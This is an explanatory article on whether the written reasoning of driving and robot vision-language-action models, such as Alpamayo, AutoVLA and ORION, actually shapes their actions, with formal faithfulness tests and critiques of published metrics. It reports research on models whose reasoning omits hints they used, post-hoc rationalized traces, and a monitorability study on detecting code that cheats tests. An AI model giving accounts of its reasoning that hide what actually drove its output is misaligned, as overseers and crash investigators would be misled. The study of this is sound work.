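# Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Driving and Robot Models

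## How driving and robot models reason in words before they act

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs actions, such as a path for a car or motor commands for a robot arm. Engineers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which can already answer written questions about images, and training it to output actions as well. The VLA can therefore generate text too, and many recent ones generate a short piece of reasoning before each action. For example, a driving model may generate a sentence about a person stepping onto a crosswalk, then output a path that stops the car.

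Researchers call the text these models write before acting a chain of thought. The term comes from language models, which often answer hard questions better when they first work through them in writing. "Reasoning trace" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the text records the process that led to the action, which is the central question about these models. A trace can contain a correct description of the scene, and even of the maneuver that follows, without having influenced that maneuver. Judging whether it did requires some knowledge of how the developers connected the text to the action.

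### From camera frames to waypoints

A good example is Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. The publicly downloadable version has about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. NVIDIA renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, but the older name still appears in research papers.

According to the model card (the data sheet that accompanies a released model) for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the network receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering the last 0.4 seconds, and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The motion history and any written instructions also become tokens, and all the tokens form a single sequence.

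The network's backbone, its large vision-language component, then writes the trace one token at a time. The trace links a driving decision, such as yielding, to the things in the scene that motivated it, a format NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation." The trace is usually one sentence long, though some printed examples have two or three.

A smaller network, the action decoder, now produces the movement by a diffusion-style method called flow matching. It starts from random noise in place of 64 pairs of numbers, each pair an acceleration and a curvature for one tenth of a second. In five to ten small steps it turns the noise into a plausible maneuver:

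a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ · v(a(t), o, Reason)

Here, a is the list of accelerations and curvatures, δ is the step size, o is the images and motion history, Reason is the trace, and v is the correction the decoder predicts. A simple vehicle model converts the result into 64 future positions, called waypoints, that cover the next 6.4 seconds. If the plan is correct, the waypoints cluster before the crosswalk.

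Generating the reasoning text takes up most of the time between input and planned path. On a workstation graphics card, NVIDIA's researchers measured 99 milliseconds in total, 70 of which went to generating forty tokens of text. A version that skips the text takes 29 milliseconds.

### Routes from the text to the action

In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) have a driving model output words and movements in one sequence of tokens. They grouped recorded vehicle motion into 2,048 typical short movements, each a small change in position and heading, and added a token for each to a language model's vocabulary. The model writes its reasoning and then outputs movement tokens, which a lookup table converts into a path. Each movement token depends on the images and on all earlier tokens, including the reasoning. The model also has a "fast thinking" mode, in which the movement tokens come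 right after a fixed statement that the scene needs no reasoning.

In Alpamayo the connection is less direct. As the backbone processes the images and writes the trace, it stores intermediate values for every token in a key-value cache, which it uses to compute later tokens. The action decoder also reads this cache. It therefore receives each word as an internal state that already carries information from the images, because the backbone computed that state with the images in its context.

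NVIDIA's engineers also blocked the decoder's gradients from reaching the backbone, so the decoder learns to use whatever trace it receives without changing how the backbone generates it. The backbone learns to link words to motion separately, by predicting the path as 128 discrete tokens after the text during training. The car does not use this token format on the road.

ORION (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the narrowest link between reasoning and action. A language model works through a series of questions and answers in which it describes the scene, reviews what happened earlier, analyzes the situation and reasons about the action. Its answer to a final planning question contains one special planning token. A generative planner, a network that can propose several plausible paths, works only from that token's internal representation, a single list of numbers that has to combine information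 from the written answers, the scene, the history and the instruction.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, give a notation that covers all of these designs. Given the scene and other inputs x, the model samples a trace c from p(c | x) and then a trajectory a from p(a | c, x). The trace can be unfaithful because the trajectory also depends directly on x, which includes the images, and how much the trace affects the trajectory depends on training. If the trace were a true bottleneck, the second expression would be p(a | c), and the model could respond to a pedestrian only if the trace conveyed that one was there.

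### How the models learn to write and to drive

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded drives paired with written explanations, making the recorded words and path more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Zhou and colleagues trained AutoVLA with SFT and then RL, grading its planning and penalizing needlessly long reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers also used SFT and then RL, rewarding reasoning traces that agree with expert reasoning and with the model's own path. Fu and colleagues describe only supervised training for ORION.

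The explanations used for training come mostly from other models. Zhou and colleagues had a larger vision-language model write about 53,000 of them, with the driver's actual maneuver as a hint. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA assembled 700,000 labeled video segments, roughly a tenth of them with human-verified labels. The automatic labelers, models such as GPT-5, were given the two seconds before each decision and the six seconds after it. NVIDIA instructed them to take causes only from the first two seconds, so that no trace would cite an event that had not happened yet. This is a sensible precaution, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still teaches the model to write a plausible reason for an action the labeler already knew. Neither pipeline had access to the driver's thoughts. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that SFT does not force the trace and the path to agree.

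It therefore matters which training stages a given model went through, and for Alpamayo this is easy to get wrong. The RL experiments in NVIDIA's paper used a model of 0.5 billion parameters. The 10-billion-parameter model that people download was not trained with RL, according to the page of its code repository, also titled *Alpamayo 1*. Its successor was, according to NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

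According to NVIDIA's documents, the two models differ in more than post-training, although Manalu and colleagues compare them as models that "differ only in post-training". Alpamayo-1.5 has a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2 instead of Cosmos-Reason, and its training data contained 3 million traces, compared with 700,000 for the other model. If the two behave differently, RL is one of several possible explanations.

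Alpamayo-R1's backbone goes by more than one name. NVIDIA identifies it as Cosmos-Reason, its own vision-language model, but the paper's experiments on model size used versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. An outside user, sasa2000, extracted the language part of the released model and published it in Qwen3 format as *Alpamayo-R1-10B Text-Only*. This unofficial upload is weak evidence, but it suggests that "Qwen" may refer to the architecture and "Cosmos-Reason" to NVIDIA's trained version of it.

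| Model | Backbone | What it writes | How the text can reach the action | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Structured analysis of the scene, or a short template | Movement tokens follow the text in one sequence | SFT, then RL |
| Alpamayo-R1 (released 10B model) | Cosmos-Reason | Short chain of causation | Diffusion decoder reads the cached state of images and text | SFT, no RL |
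| Alpamayo-1.5 | Cosmos-Reason2 | Short chain of causation | Same as Alpamayo-R1 | Includes RL |
| ORION | Vicuna v1.5 | Series of questions and answers | One planning token conditions a generative planner | Supervised |

### How researchers score a path

The usual measure of a trajectory is its distance from another one. For two paths with waypoints w₁ … w_H and w′₁ … w′_H, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the endpoints:

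ADE = (1/H) · Σ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖  FDE = ‖w_H − w′_H‖

If two three-point paths are 0, 1 and 2 meters apart at successive points, their average displacement error (ADE) is 1 meter and their final displacement error (FDE) is 2 meters. Developers normally compare the model's path with the human driver's, so a low error is good. Experimenters who edit a model's reasoning trace use the same formulas to compare the paths before and after the edit, and in that case a low number means that the edit hardly changed the car's path.

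Many papers report a more lenient variant, minADE₆, which lets the model predict six paths and counts only the closest. The small Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.955 meters on this measure at a horizon of six seconds. The single most likely path from a model at the same stage of training was off by 2.12 meters, although NVIDIA's researchers measured the two on somewhat different evaluation data.

Comparisons of this sort are open-loop tests, in which the model makes predictions from a recording but doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what it sees next. A small steering error can put the car in a position that no human driver in the recordings occupied, and the model has to make its next prediction from there. A model with good open-loop scores may therefore still drive badly in a closed-loop test.

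ORION's main results come from closed-loop tests. It successfully completed 54.62 percent of 220 short simulated routes and earned a driving score of 77.74, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in its AlpaSim simulator on 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The model controls only the test car in these scenes, and the other cars and pedestrians replay their recorded movements regardless of what it does.

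### Embodied chain of thought

Zawalski and colleagues (2024) brought the practice of writing before acting to robot arms in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started from OpenVLA, an open model that goes straight from an image and an instruction to an arm movement, and trained it to write text before each movement. The text covers a plan, the current sub-task and the motion it calls for, then the positions of the gripper and of the objects in view. They called this reasoning "embodied" because it includes those positions, which have to come from the image, whereas a general plan can be written without reference to the scene.

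Zawalski and colleagues reported that the success rate rose by 28 percentage points on tasks requiring generalization, with no additional robot data. They also found that people could interpret the robot's failures more easily and correct its behavior in plain language. Both findings became standard reasons for adding text to a VLA. The gain was relative to OpenVLA, then the strongest open model of its kind, and may not hold for newer models. A higher success rate alone also does not establish that the written plan guides the arm, because training on plans and positions may have improved the network in other ways.

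### What developers say the text is for

Developers claim, first, that the text improves driving. NVIDIA's researchers describe reasoning as a functional part of the system and compare it with a version that outputs only paths. With reasoning, minADE₆ at six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 meters on difficult recorded scenes, and the car left the road in 11 percent of simulated scenarios, down from 17 percent.

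Some of the advertised gains are much weaker than that. The "25% reduction" in close encounters is a fall from 4 percent (±3 points) to 3 percent (±2 points), or about one incident in 75 scenes. When the simulator counts only close encounters that were the car's own fault, the average distance between events barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometers.

NVIDIA also presents the text as an explanation, with few qualifications. For Alpamayo 2 Super, the current 32-billion-parameter model, it promises a trace that "explains the reasoning behind the decision" and a maneuver label that "captures the model's intent". When it introduced the first Alpamayo, it wrote of traces that "mirror human thought processes". Driving scores cannot support these claims about what produced the action, because a model might drive better after training on explanations even if the sentences it writes do not affect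 its actions.

NVIDIA's researchers suggest that a system could check the reasoning trace for safety while the car is moving, but this check can catch a bad plan only if the plan appears in the trace. In *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, NVIDIA recommends using Alpamayo 2 Super to label new driving data with reasoning traces and to evaluate the outputs of smaller in-car models. Smaller models trained on those labels will learn to explain decisions as the larger model does, whether or not its explanations are sound.

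Other researchers at NVIDIA are more guarded. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 171 papers on reasoning in autonomous driving. They grant that text is readable, so annotators can supervise it and passengers can understand it, but they see its link to action as its main weakness. Language describes geometry and motion only indirectly, and a trace may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action, a danger they call "post-hoc rationalization".

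### The precedent in language models

The suspicion that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer started with text-only models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and justified the answer without mentioning the pattern.

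In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with filler. How much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most of the tasks they studied, larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

Newer models trained specifically to reason at length still have this problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions and examined the cases where a model used them. In many settings, less than 20 percent of the reasoning traces from those cases mentioned the hint.

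In the multiple-choice experiments, an intervention had worked if the answer changed, say from (B) to (A). A driving model outputs a path, which shifts slightly with almost any change to its input, so researchers who apply these tests to driving models have to decide how large a shift counts as a response.

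## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

What the experimenter hopes to learn determines how far a path must move before an edit counts as successful. Researchers usually want to know whether the reasoning is "faithful," but they use the word for several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from work on language-processing models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished a plausible explanation, which convinces the people who read it, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes them for its real ones.

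Suppose a car slows near a cyclist and its trace reads "slow down for the cyclist ahead," but the model was reacting to the brake lights of the van in front. A crash investigator who relies on the trace could wrongly conclude that the model responds to cyclists. The car might not slow for a cyclist when there is no van ahead.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew some practical rules from the distinction. Researchers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to judge it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's computation would already understand the model. Nor can they measure it against answer keys written by people, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. The rule about answer keys matters a great deal for driving. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, an engineer needs a trace that mentions the pedestrian,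 because it correctly explains why the car braked even though it misdescribes the street.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against calling a design interpretable just because its builders say so, a warning that applies to any model that writes its reasoning before acting. The fact that people work better with explanations is also weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Zawalski and colleagues found that people could more easily correct a robot whose plans they could read, which is good evidence that the text is useful but, for the same reason, weak evidence that it is faithful.

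### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that chose the action. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The model writes that the adjacent lane is clear and that the dashed center line permits crossing, and the car changes lanes. The reasoning is faithful if those statements determine the maneuver, and it is also functional if the car would have handled the tree worse without them.

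Written reasoning can improve a model's performance without being faithful. For example, training on written explanations might teach a driving model to attend to brake lights two cars ahead, which makes it a better driver. The sentences it writes about brake lights may still have no effect on how it drives. If so, the car would brake in the same place even if those sentences were replaced with sentences about the weather.

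A faithful trace can also make driving worse. For example, a model may write that an animal is in the road when the street is empty, and stop because it wrote this. The trace correctly records why the car stopped, even though the car had no need to stop. A trace can also be neither faithful nor useful, as when a model writes "keep lane, the road is clear" in almost every scene but plans from the images alone.

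Foutter and colleagues propose erasing the fallen tree from the image and checking that the car continues straight. A model with faithful reasoning should pass this test, but so should a model whose plan doesn't depend on its text. With the tree gone, that model plans a straight path and also writes a different sentence, because both outputs depend on the same images. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber, who tested three driving models in *VLADriveBench*, attribute the close match between ORION's text and its speed to this kind of parallel response. To find out whether the text affects the plan, an experimenter has to change the text and keep the scene the same.

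### A chain from the scene to the action

Foutter and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. As before, x stands for the images and other inputs, c for the trace and a for the trajectory. They divide the trace into three stages: a description of the scene (c₁), a justification for the coming move (c₂) and a label for the maneuver (c₃), such as "yield, lane keeping." Any model that writes these stages in order and then acts fits the following formula:

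p(a, c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | c₁, x) · p(c₃ | c₁, c₂, x) · p(a | c, x)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any model. The images appear in every factor, so the model can use them again at each stage, including the last, and the text may have no effect on the path.

For a faithful model, Foutter and colleagues propose a much stronger condition:

p(a, c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | c₁) · p(c₃ | c₂) · p(a | c₃)

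Here each stage depends only on the one before it, so the stages form a first-order Markov chain. The images affect the description, the description affects the justification, the justification affects the label, and the label alone determines how likely each path is. Foutter and colleagues chose this structure partly because it lets an examiner check each link separately.

A formula for how outputs vary together does not settle what causes what, so they add an intervention test. They call a model "mechanistically faithful" if the following holds for every stage k and every replacement text c′:

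p(a | do(c_k = c′), x, earlier stages) = the average of p(a | c₃) over the later stages that the model writes after c′

The "do" on the left means that an experimenter has overwritten stage k and left the images unchanged. The right side contains no x, so once the text is fixed, the images have no further influence on the path. If the experimenter replaces the label "lane keeping" with "turn right," the car must turn right, even if the images had originally led it to stay in its lane. The model must also rewrite everything that follows the edit. Changing the scene description but keeping the old maneuver label is a different experiment.

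Foutter and colleagues consider this test generally impractical to optimize for directly, so they substitute checks on finished traces. For two items u and v, let R(u, v) be 1 if v is consistent in meaning with u, and 0 if it is not. They multiply five such checks to get a score, F:

F = R(x, c₁) · R(c₁, c₂) · R(c₂, c₃) · R(c₃, a) · R(c₂, a)

If any check fails, F is zero. The last check compares the justification directly with the path, because a path can fit the label but not the stated reasons. During training, a learned critic estimates each R.

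By their Proposition 1, if a model is mechanistically faithful and R is a perfect judge, every trace the model produces has F = 1. Foutter and colleagues point out that the converse fails, since a model could write a flawless trace and compute its path some other way. They conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

### A faithful trace that fails the checks

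They are right that consistency is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary has a gap.

The proposition requires the average of F to be 1, but a model can satisfy the strict chain exactly and still score lower. For example, in 2 of every 100 attempts on an empty street, such a model might write "A pedestrian is crossing," give a justification that follows from that sentence, choose the label "yield," and brake. If an experimenter overwrites the description with "The street is empty," the model writes a new justification and drives on. This model passes the intervention test at every stage. But R(x, c₁) is 0 in those two attempts because no pedestrian is in the images, so the average of F is at most 0.98.

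The error is in the proof sketch, where Foutter and colleagues write that, for neighboring stages, the factor p(c_k | c_{k−1}) "directly realizes the semantic relation," so the check must equal 1. That is true only if each stage's output is always correct given the previous stage. The chain condition restricts what a stage depends on but doesn't require its output to be correct. An action decoder that steered right whenever the label was "turn left" would depend perfectly on the label and satisfy the intervention equation, but it would fail R(c₃, a) every time.

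The fifth check could fail even if every link were accurate. Suppose the justification is that a speed bump ahead requires walking pace, and the label is "speed adapt," which in their vocabulary covers curves, grades, ramps, roundabouts and speed bumps. The path depends only on the label, so the car slows slightly, as it would for a gentle curve. The label fits the justification and the path fits the label, but slowing slightly contradicts a justification that calls for walking pace.

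Foutter and colleagues write that each stage should summarize all the task-relevant information from the earlier ones. The proposition holds if this requirement and accuracy at every stage are added as explicit premises. It then means that a model that makes no mistakes and leaves nothing out will have no inconsistencies, which is close to true by definition.

Foutter and colleagues describe the five checks as a filter for unfaithful traces, but the filter also removes faithful records of bad reasoning. If each check passed 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, F would average about 0.77 (0.95 to the fifth power) even in a model whose text fully controlled the car. A low average might therefore mean that the text has no influence on the path, or that it has plenty of influence and is often wrong. A developer who confused the two could respond to hallucinated pedestrians by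 making the car follow its text more closely, even though the text is what's wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues ran Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty suburban road in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model hallucinated speed bumps and animals in its written reasoning, got stuck, and failed to complete the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time. This suggests that the ungrounded text had kept the car from finishing, but it doesn't quite show that, because an instruction to accelerate might also overcome hesitation caused by the simulator's images, which looked unlike anything in the model's real-world training data. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text would have been a cleaner test.

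The pairwise checks are still useful, because a passenger wants the car to reason correctly and its text to reveal what it is doing. But R is a judgment about meaning, and in practice people or models make it by human standards. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, it therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### The route that the chain leaves out

Current models' designs do not enforce the strict chain, which is a more basic problem with using it as a standard for them. Alpamayo's action decoder, for example, reads the cached values for both the images and the text. It could learn to ignore the images when it plans a path, but the design does not require it to.

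The strict chain is also probably undesirable in a car. The maneuver vocabulary in the prompts that Foutter and colleagues print has seven labels for speed and eleven for steering, which allows at most 77 combinations. If the path depended only on these labels, "set speed tracking, lane keeping" would produce the same spread of paths on a straight highway as on a mountain bend. A longer trace could carry more detail, but a planner has to place waypoints within a lane, often to within a fraction of a meter, and people don't describe roads that precisely.

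Safety is also a concern, because a car that acted only on its written reasoning could not respond to a pedestrian the reasoning left out. Nguyen and colleagues describe a tradeoff in how tightly the text is coupled to the car's actions. Tight coupling makes the text informative but lets errors in it reach the steering and brakes, while loose coupling protects the car from those errors but makes the text a poor explanation.

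So it is more useful to ask how much of the scene's effect on the action passes through the text. Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar position on explanations in general. They argued that an explanation simplifies a computation, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is, which might vary between models and tasks or between kinds of input. Variation between kinds of input seems realistic for driving. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, false text could override the images for a pedestrian near the curb but not for a car stopped in the lane.

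### Dividing the effect between text and images

Causal mediation analysis is one way to measure faithfulness. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies it to language models, using definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001. The paper treats the written reasoning as a mediator, something that lies between a cause and its effect. The method divides the input's total effect on the answer into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through the reasoning.

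Take a made-up driving model that writes a warning whenever a pedestrian is present and never otherwise. Experimenters can also overwrite its trace, and they measure how often the car brakes:

| What the cameras show | What the trace contains | P(brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | A warning about the pedestrian | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian | "The road is clear" | 0.90 |
| No pedestrian | "The road is clear" | 0.05 |

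When the model writes its own reasoning, it brakes with probability 0.95 if there is a pedestrian and 0.05 if there isn't, so the pedestrian's total effect is 0.90. Adding the pedestrian to the scene while holding the text at "The road is clear" raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, a direct effect of 0.85. Letting the text change as well raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, so the text accounts for the remaining 0.05, or about 6 percent of the total.

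This is weak partial mediation. The trace is mostly not the reason the car brakes, but the warning still halves the share of encounters in which the car fails to brake, from 10 percent to 5. The 0.90 in the middle row is reassuring because it means the car usually brakes for a pedestrian even when its trace contains a false all-clear. Under the strict chain, the probability of braking in that case would be 0.05.

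The table does not include the combination of an empty road and a trace with a false warning. Suppose the car brakes in that case with probability 0.60. The experimenters could then do the calculation in the other order. Adding the warning first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60, and then adding the pedestrian raises it to 0.95. The total increase is still 0.90, but now the text accounts for 0.55 and the images for 0.35.

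Both calculations are valid, but their answers differ because the two causes overlap. A visible pedestrian is nearly enough on its own to make the car brake, and a written warning is too, to a lesser extent. An experimenter who edits the text only in scenes with real pedestrians will therefore find that the text hardly affects braking, while inserting warnings on empty roads would show a large effect in the same model.

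This could account for some of the disagreement in published results. Nguyen and colleagues got strong effects from Alpamayo-1.5 when they inserted warnings into its reasoning on empty roads, while *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that inserting contradictory reasoning left paths nearly unchanged whenever the model had images or the car's recent motion. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of a trace moved the path at most about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. That fifth is not the text's share as the table defines it, because blanking the cameras removes the road as well as the pedestrian.

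Overlap may also explain an odd result in language models. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of its traces and the second in 54.3 percent. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of the computation that produces the answer, the first model changed its answers less. One would expect a larger shift when the reasoning matters more, so the size of the shift ranked the two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues concluded that this measure is unreliable by itself.

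Another limit of mediation analysis is that it counts every effect that passes through the trace, whether or not the meaning of the words causes it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the method to estimate how much of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In driving, Nguyen and colleagues found that they could slow ORION with a trace that repeated a single word. Such a trace affects the car, but it is still decorative reasoning because the meaning of its words has no effect.

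### The mutual-information criterion

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) offer a different test in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, a study of Alpamayo-R1. They adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, then propose that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

I(c; a | x) ≈ 0

The quantity on the left is the mutual information between the trace and the trajectory, given the scene. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the path for someone who already knows the scene:

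I(c; a | x) = H(a | x) − H(a | c, x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mayumu and colleagues reason that a trace grounded in the scene, unlike one written after the fact to justify the path, should add nothing to what the scene already determines.

Reasoning that the model ignores meets this criterion perfectly, even if the text has nothing to do with driving. When the model ignores its own text, p(a | c, x) equals p(a | x), so the two entropies are the same and the mutual information is zero.

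Now suppose a model's written reasoning fully determines what the car does. A traffic light turns yellow at a distance where stopping and continuing are both reasonable, and the model writes "stop" in half of its attempts and "proceed" in the other half. Given only the scene, there is one bit of uncertainty about what the car will do, and reading the trace removes all of it. The mutual information is therefore one bit, so the model fails even though its reasoning decides the action every time.

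If that model always wrote "stop" at yellow lights, the value would fall to zero, even though the link between its text and its brakes had not changed. The mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the trace, so a model that always writes the same thing for a given scene passes automatically. The partially mediated model from the table would also come close to passing. If it wrote a warning half the time when a pedestrian was present and "The road is clear" the other half, the mutual information between its text and its braking would be about 0.007 bits.

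The criterion does catch one kind of bad explanation. If a model chose its path at random and then described it, the text would reveal the choice and the mutual information would be high. But mutual information was also high for the yellow-light model, so it cannot distinguish text that determines the path from text that only reports it.

Mayumu and colleagues also found that changing only the random seed changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation in 88 of 100 driving clips. They take this as a sign that the model samples its reasoning from a broad range of possibilities instead of deriving it from the scene. They may be right, but faithful reasoning can also vary from seed to seed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption in the field that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and similar outputs. The inputs here were the same, but the seed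 can change the path as well as the text. If the path changed to match the new explanation, the variation would be evidence of faithfulness.

Researchers who study the monitoring of language models treat a high value of the same quantity as desirable. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to predict some property y of its output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Let δ be the best possible gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. They prove that

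0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(y; c | x))

Because y is a property of the output, the gain can be positive only if I(c; a | x) is also positive, where a is now the model's answer. Anwar and colleagues reward models for increasing I(c; a | x), but note that a positive value is not enough, since an explanation that is written after the fact or quotes the answer can also produce one.

Jia and colleagues' framework contains the condition that full mediation does imply. It has the same three ingredients in a different order:

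I(x; a | c) ≈ 0

Once the trace is known, the scene should provide almost no further information about the action. This property is called completeness, and it is the information-theoretic counterpart of the rule that images may affect the action only through the text. The yellow-light model satisfies it, but a car that writes a poem and drives without using it does not, because the images still help predict the path after the poem is known.

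Completeness can also mislead, because a model might write a commentary that covers everything the path depends on, then plan from the images without using the commentary. The model would pass a completeness test because the scene would add no information about the path beyond what the commentary contains. Jia and colleagues therefore require two further properties. Sufficiency means that H(a | c) is low, so the trace contains enough information to predict the action. Necessity means that the action depends causally on the trace. Recordings can in principle reveal sufficiency and completeness, which concern how traces, scenes and actions vary together, but establishing necessity requires changing the trace and observing what the car does.

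## Scoring whether the reasoning matches the scene

Without changing the model's inputs, researchers can check whether a trace describes the scene correctly, a property called grounding. Grounding does not show that the text affects the car, but it still matters because a false sentence can mislead anyone who relies on it.

To score grounding, researchers first have to decide what a trace should mention, because a city street contains dozens of objects and a typical Alpamayo trace is one sentence long. Much of the disagreement between published scores comes from differences in this decision.

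### Matching named objects to labels

Mayumu and colleagues compare the kinds of object that a trace names with the kinds that were near the car:

entity fidelity = |N ∩ P| / |N ∪ R|

N is the set of object types named in the trace, P is the set present according to the dataset's labels, and R is the part of P close enough to the car to count as relevant. The bars mean "number of items in." Inventing an object or omitting a relevant one makes the denominator larger than the numerator, which lowers the score.

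Suppose a car is following another car while a pedestrian walks on the sidewalk and a third car is stopped in the next lane. The relevant object types are lead vehicle, pedestrian and adjacent vehicle. The model writes, "Slow down for the lead vehicle." The trace names one of these three types, so its entity fidelity is 1/3, or 33 percent. If it had also named a tram that wasn't there, the score would be 1/4.

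Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 on 100 recorded clips from NVIDIA's driving data, three times each with different random seeds. They searched the 300 traces for keywords covering ten kinds of object, then compared the matches with automatically generated labels within half a second of each prediction. In the 282 runs that had labeled obstacles, entity fidelity averaged 35.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 31 points. They counted 25 hallucinations, a rate of 8.9 percent. In 94 runs, the trace omitted a pedestrian they counted as relevant.

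The abstract of Mayumu and colleagues' revised version repeats the count of 94 missed pedestrians and gives an "overall fidelity" of 42.5 percent, described as reasoning "matching scene reality less than half the time." That description is inaccurate because the figure averages entity fidelity with a score for whether the car took the action stated in the trace. The abstract also says pedestrians were missed in a third of "pedestrian-relevant scenes," but 94 is a third of all 282 runs, whether or not a pedestrian was nearby. Since each clip was run three times, the 94 cases could come from as few as 32 clips.

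Because hallucinations are so rare, most of the shortfall in entity fidelity must come from omissions, and many of these may be intentional. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that NVIDIA designed its training traces to include only the factors that motivate a driving decision, and it criticizes earlier datasets for describing surroundings that did not directly affect the car's behavior. The sentence about the lead vehicle is therefore the kind of trace NVIDIA wanted, but it scores 33 percent, close to the average that Mayumu and colleagues found.

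A trace may omit a pedestrian because the model failed to detect the person, or because it detected someone on the sidewalk and correctly ignored them. More worryingly, the pedestrian may have changed the car's path without being mentioned in the trace. Only this last case is clearly unfaithful, and entity fidelity cannot distinguish it from the other two. A car can steer around a pedestrian its trace omits, although Mayumu and colleagues penalize omissions because "missed obstacles cause collisions."

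The distance rules also make omissions more likely. A pedestrian is relevant within 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and 15 meters to either side, which includes someone walking away on the sidewalk behind it. A lead vehicle is any vehicle ahead and less than 4 meters to either side, a strip about two lanes wide. An adjacent vehicle is any vehicle 2 to 8 meters to the side. A car ahead and 3 meters to the left therefore belongs to both categories, and a trace that mentions it only as the lead vehicle loses credit for omitting an adjacent one.

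Keyword matching adds its own errors. It finds "pedestrian" in "no pedestrians nearby" and may find no keyword in "someone stepping off the curb." The automatic labels cover only automobiles, people, trailers and trams. If the model writes "Stop for the red light" while a pedestrian waits on the corner, the program cannot confirm the light from the labels. Even if the program ignores the unlabeled light, the trace scores zero because it doesn't mention the pedestrian.

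The hallucination rate is more useful because it doesn't depend on which objects a short explanation ought to include, but it still depends on the labels. Mentions of a lead vehicle matched the labels 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for crossing traffic. The wide strip for lead vehicles probably accounts for part of that difference.

Mayumu and colleagues also found that runs with an overall fidelity of at least 50 percent had an average displacement error of 1.69 meters, compared with 2.28 meters for the rest. They treat this as evidence that low fidelity can be a sign of bad driving. But crowded streets could produce the same correlation, since they contain more objects for a trace to omit and are harder to drive through.

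### Simulated scenes with one important object

A simulator provides much better ground truth because the experimenters place the objects themselves. Nguyen and colleagues built scenes in CARLA with clear weather, no background traffic and exactly one critical feature: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. In some pedestrian scenes, a person stands or walks in the car's lane. In others, the person crosses the road, timed to be either in the car's path when it arrives or already out of it. The stopped car either blocks the lane or, as a control, stands in the adjacent lane. In each traffic-light scene, the researchers froze the light at red or green and kept all other lights green.

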